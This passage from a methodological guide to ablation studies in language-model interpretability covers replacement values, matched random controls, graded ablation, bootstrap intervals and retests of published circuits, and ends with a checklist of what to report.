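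One author wrote the report, which covers one layer of one model and has not been peer reviewed. Retraining the autoencoder from two other random starting points gave the same qualitative result, but the percentages come from a single run. The author didn't try resample ablation or natural text.

### Two studies whose main results held

Two larger studies from 2026 repeated their main tests with other replacement values and reached the same conclusions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used gradients to rank the parts of five language models by importance for each of six tasks. It then selected the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples and zeroed them together on new examples.

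The study used two scores. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses from zeroing a task's own set than from zeroing a random set of the same size and type, as a share of its intact accuracy. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy drop from zeroing a task's own set minus the average drop from zeroing the other tasks' sets, in percentage points. The table gives averages over models and tasks for two gradient methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching changes how gradients flow back through some layers.

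| Parts and gradient method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

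With either replacement value, sets of neurons were specific to their task and sets of larger components mostly were not. The accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components, but at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Some individual results changed more than the averages. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of the neurons chosen with relevance patching fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Both ablations used the same preselected sets, so the agreement doesn't show that they would rank single neurons similarly.

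The second study compared three replacement values and found much larger differences in the size of the effect. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

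| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every cell the damage was greater within the domain than outside it, which supports the claim that the neurons are specialised. But counterfactual ablation did between 2.3 and 8.3 times as much damage within the domain as the other methods. Han and colleagues expected this, because activations from a problem with a different answer push the model towards that answer. The domain that lost the most also changed, from formal reasoning with counterfactual and mean ablation to language with zeroing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the damage occurs than of how much a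 domain depends on its neurons.

### Random units of the same size

Removing even randomly chosen parts of a network often does some harm. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the 1% of units most closely tied to syntax lowered performance by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage had little to do with which units were selected. The choice of heads mattered much more in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, where zeroing the five selected mathematics heads lowered accuracy by 40.6%, compared with about 6% for five random ones.

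The random units used for comparison should come from the same layer as the tested unit and have activations and outgoing weights of similar size, because the effect of zeroing a unit grows with both, whatever the unit computes. Matching only one can mislead. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of similar size.

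A similar control overturned a claim in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that a small language model specially regulates one very large activation. When the experimenters raised that activation, the model pulled it back, while a small random channel showed only about 20% pullback. But raising the 16 largest channels together, by an amount that changed the layer's overall scale equally, produced a pullback similar to the large activation's, so the model was responding to the overall scale rather than to that particular activation.

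Other effects remain when the comparison features are matched for activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each feature that responds to a single token with five random features of similar activation at the same positions in the text. Ablating the single-token features did more damage, even in the quarter with the smallest activations.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) built a matched control set for its removal of 1,000 weights. It sorted the weights in each matrix into ten bins by absolute value, then drew as many random weights from each bin as the targeted set had in that bin. A researcher can do the same for units by sorting each layer's units into bins by activation size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead adds random features until their combined contribution roughly equals that of the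 targeted features.

A matched comparison tests whether a unit matters more than the size of its activation would predict. If the unit matters partly because its activation is large, the comparison doesn't count that part of its importance.

A few random draws aren't enough, because one of them may include a part the network needs to function. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time from a small Qwen model. A draw that included the first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while draws without it averaged 350. The mean of one such draw and four ordinary ones is about 41,000, which is far from all five values, so the median and the full range are more informative.

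The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If *k* of *B* random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the probability that a random set would do that much damage is about (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1). *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) drew 320 random sets, so the lowest probability it could report was 1/321, or about 0.003. The study tested 16 sets of neurons, and correcting for multiple tests raises that minimum to 16/321, or 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 318 draws, no set could have passed. By the end of training, eight of the 16 sets did more damage than every random set.

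A unit isn't necessarily specific to a task just because ablating it does more damage than ablating random units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating the larger components did more damage than ablating random sets, but with integrated gradients, ablating a task's own set did hardly more damage than ablating another task's. Ablating Huang's top five heads also damaged copying far more than ablating random heads did. The evidence that it damaged copying more than arithmetic was weaker (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger repeat). A useful second control is therefore to ablate units chosen in the same way for a different task.

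### Lowering the gate in steps

Zeroing a unit compares the network's output at only two gate values, 1 and 0. Setting the gate to values in between shows where the damage begins. Suppose two units, P and Q, each output between 8 and 10 on every input, and both output 10 on the input under test. P feeds the output directly with a weight of 0.3. Q feeds only a neuron that computes ReLU(3 − *a*), where *a* is Q's activation, and that neuron feeds the output with a weight of 1. The damage is the squared change in the output.

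| Gate | Activation | Effect through P | Effect through Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.06 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Units P and Q both have an ablation effect of 9. As we lower each unit's activation toward zero, P's effect grows steadily from the start, whereas Q has no effect until its activation drops below 3, far outside its normal range. Q's score comes entirely from another neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

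A sudden rise can be an artefact, but the same curve would reflect real dependence if Q normally switched between 0 and 10, because the neuron would then be part of how the network works. The researcher should therefore mark the unit's normal range on the plot. Loss or a logit difference is a better outcome to measure than accuracy, which jumps whenever an answer changes. A smooth curve doesn't rule out an artefact, because a hidden pathway can open as soon as the gate starts to close.

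### Restoring the unit

The fourth check is to ablate all the units in a group, put one back and measure how much performance returns. In the two small networks from the section on groups of units, with *a* = *b* = 1, this distinguishes cases that zeroing alone can't explain.

| Output | Fall when only *a* is zeroed | Gain when only *a* is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of 1 and *a* + *b* | 0 | 1 |
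| *a* × *b* | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, *a* can produce the whole output alone, but in the second it has no effect on the output without *b*. Restoring *a* while random subsets of the other units stay active covers the cases in between.

It is usually better to replace the rest of the group with mean values than with zeros, because zeroing many units at once can disrupt a network so much that no single unit can restore its performance. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used means in its main tests of selected attention heads, and used zeros only to check those tests. It cautions that performance with only the selected heads active can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

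### Intervals over inputs

An average effect needs an interval that shows how much it could change with a different sample. A common way to calculate one is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the tested inputs, allowing repeats, recalculates the average and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these averages. For text, drawing whole passages is safer than drawing single tokens, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

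Units that rank highest on one sample do so partly by chance, so their effects should be measured again on inputs not used to choose them. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Their average effect on the log-probability was 0.412, with an interval from 0.353 to 0.474. For random heads, 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. But Huang zeroed the heads throughout and acknowledges that he did not try mean ablation, so a consistent artefact of zeroing could produce the same stability.

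### Real ablation of the top units

If the scores are gradient estimates, the researcher should measure the top-ranked units directly, using the replacement value the estimate assumes. Also measuring a random sample of low-ranked units can help find important ones that the estimates ranked too low.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why importance scores need checking. Its two gradient methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with each other on the same examples. On the indirect object identification task, ablating the selected neurons did not change accuracy.

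The problem may have been how the test measured damage or selected neurons, rather than the gradients. The intact models got every answer right, so ablation could have lowered their confidence without changing their accuracy. The selected set also included only neurons that ranked highly on at least half of the examples, which could have excluded neurons that mattered on fewer. A follow-up with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B supports the second explanation. Ablating the 256 features shared across examples again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. The gradients had identified features that mattered on individual examples, but the rule for combining examples had discarded them.

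### Published circuits under other ablations

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 small circuit for the name task and showed how much small choices can change a published result. The original researchers had reported a *faithfulness* score of 87%, which is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the circuit preserves. They measured it using mean ablation on attention heads at particular token positions.

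When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the average rose to nearly 150%, so the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original researchers used the first method, and the second gave their circuit substantially higher scores.

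The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of them spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail on many individual prompts.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays did well when the rest of the model was mean-ablated, but got no answers right with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where in the model the recall happens. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both methods.

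### Reading a disagreement

Two ablation methods can give different results for the same connection without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Resample ablation swaps in the values from another input, which are identical, so the output doesn't change. Zeroing removes the positions and breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

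An earlier study counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested search algorithms that used resample ablation, and so concluded that the algorithms performed poorly. Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch and made all three algorithms score connections directly. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The damage is probably an artefact of zeroing if it begins only when the unit's value leaves its normal range, or if it passes through later neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Comparing zeroing with both mean and resample ablation can also help. If zeroing does great damage and the other two do little, the network probably depends more on the unit's constant output than on its response to the input.

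The two numbers for head 3 are compatible with the feature depending on the head's usual output, but they don't support the claim that the head passes the feature information about whether a word has been repeated. A researcher should decide which claim to test before choosing the replacement value, because otherwise it is easy to keep whichever method gives the more attractive circuit.

### What to report

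Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of ablation choices. "We ablated the unit" is therefore too vague for anyone to repeat or interpret the experiment. A report should state:

- the site, including the layer, the positions and whether the replacement comes before or after the nonlinear function and any normalisation
- the replacement value, and the reference data behind any mean, resampled activation or fitted constant
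- the outcome, the test inputs and the intact network's result on them
- the sign convention, including whether a positive number means harm and whether absolute values came before or after averaging
- the number of units ablated together and how the researcher chose them
- the controls, including what they were matched on, how many draws there were and how widely the results varied
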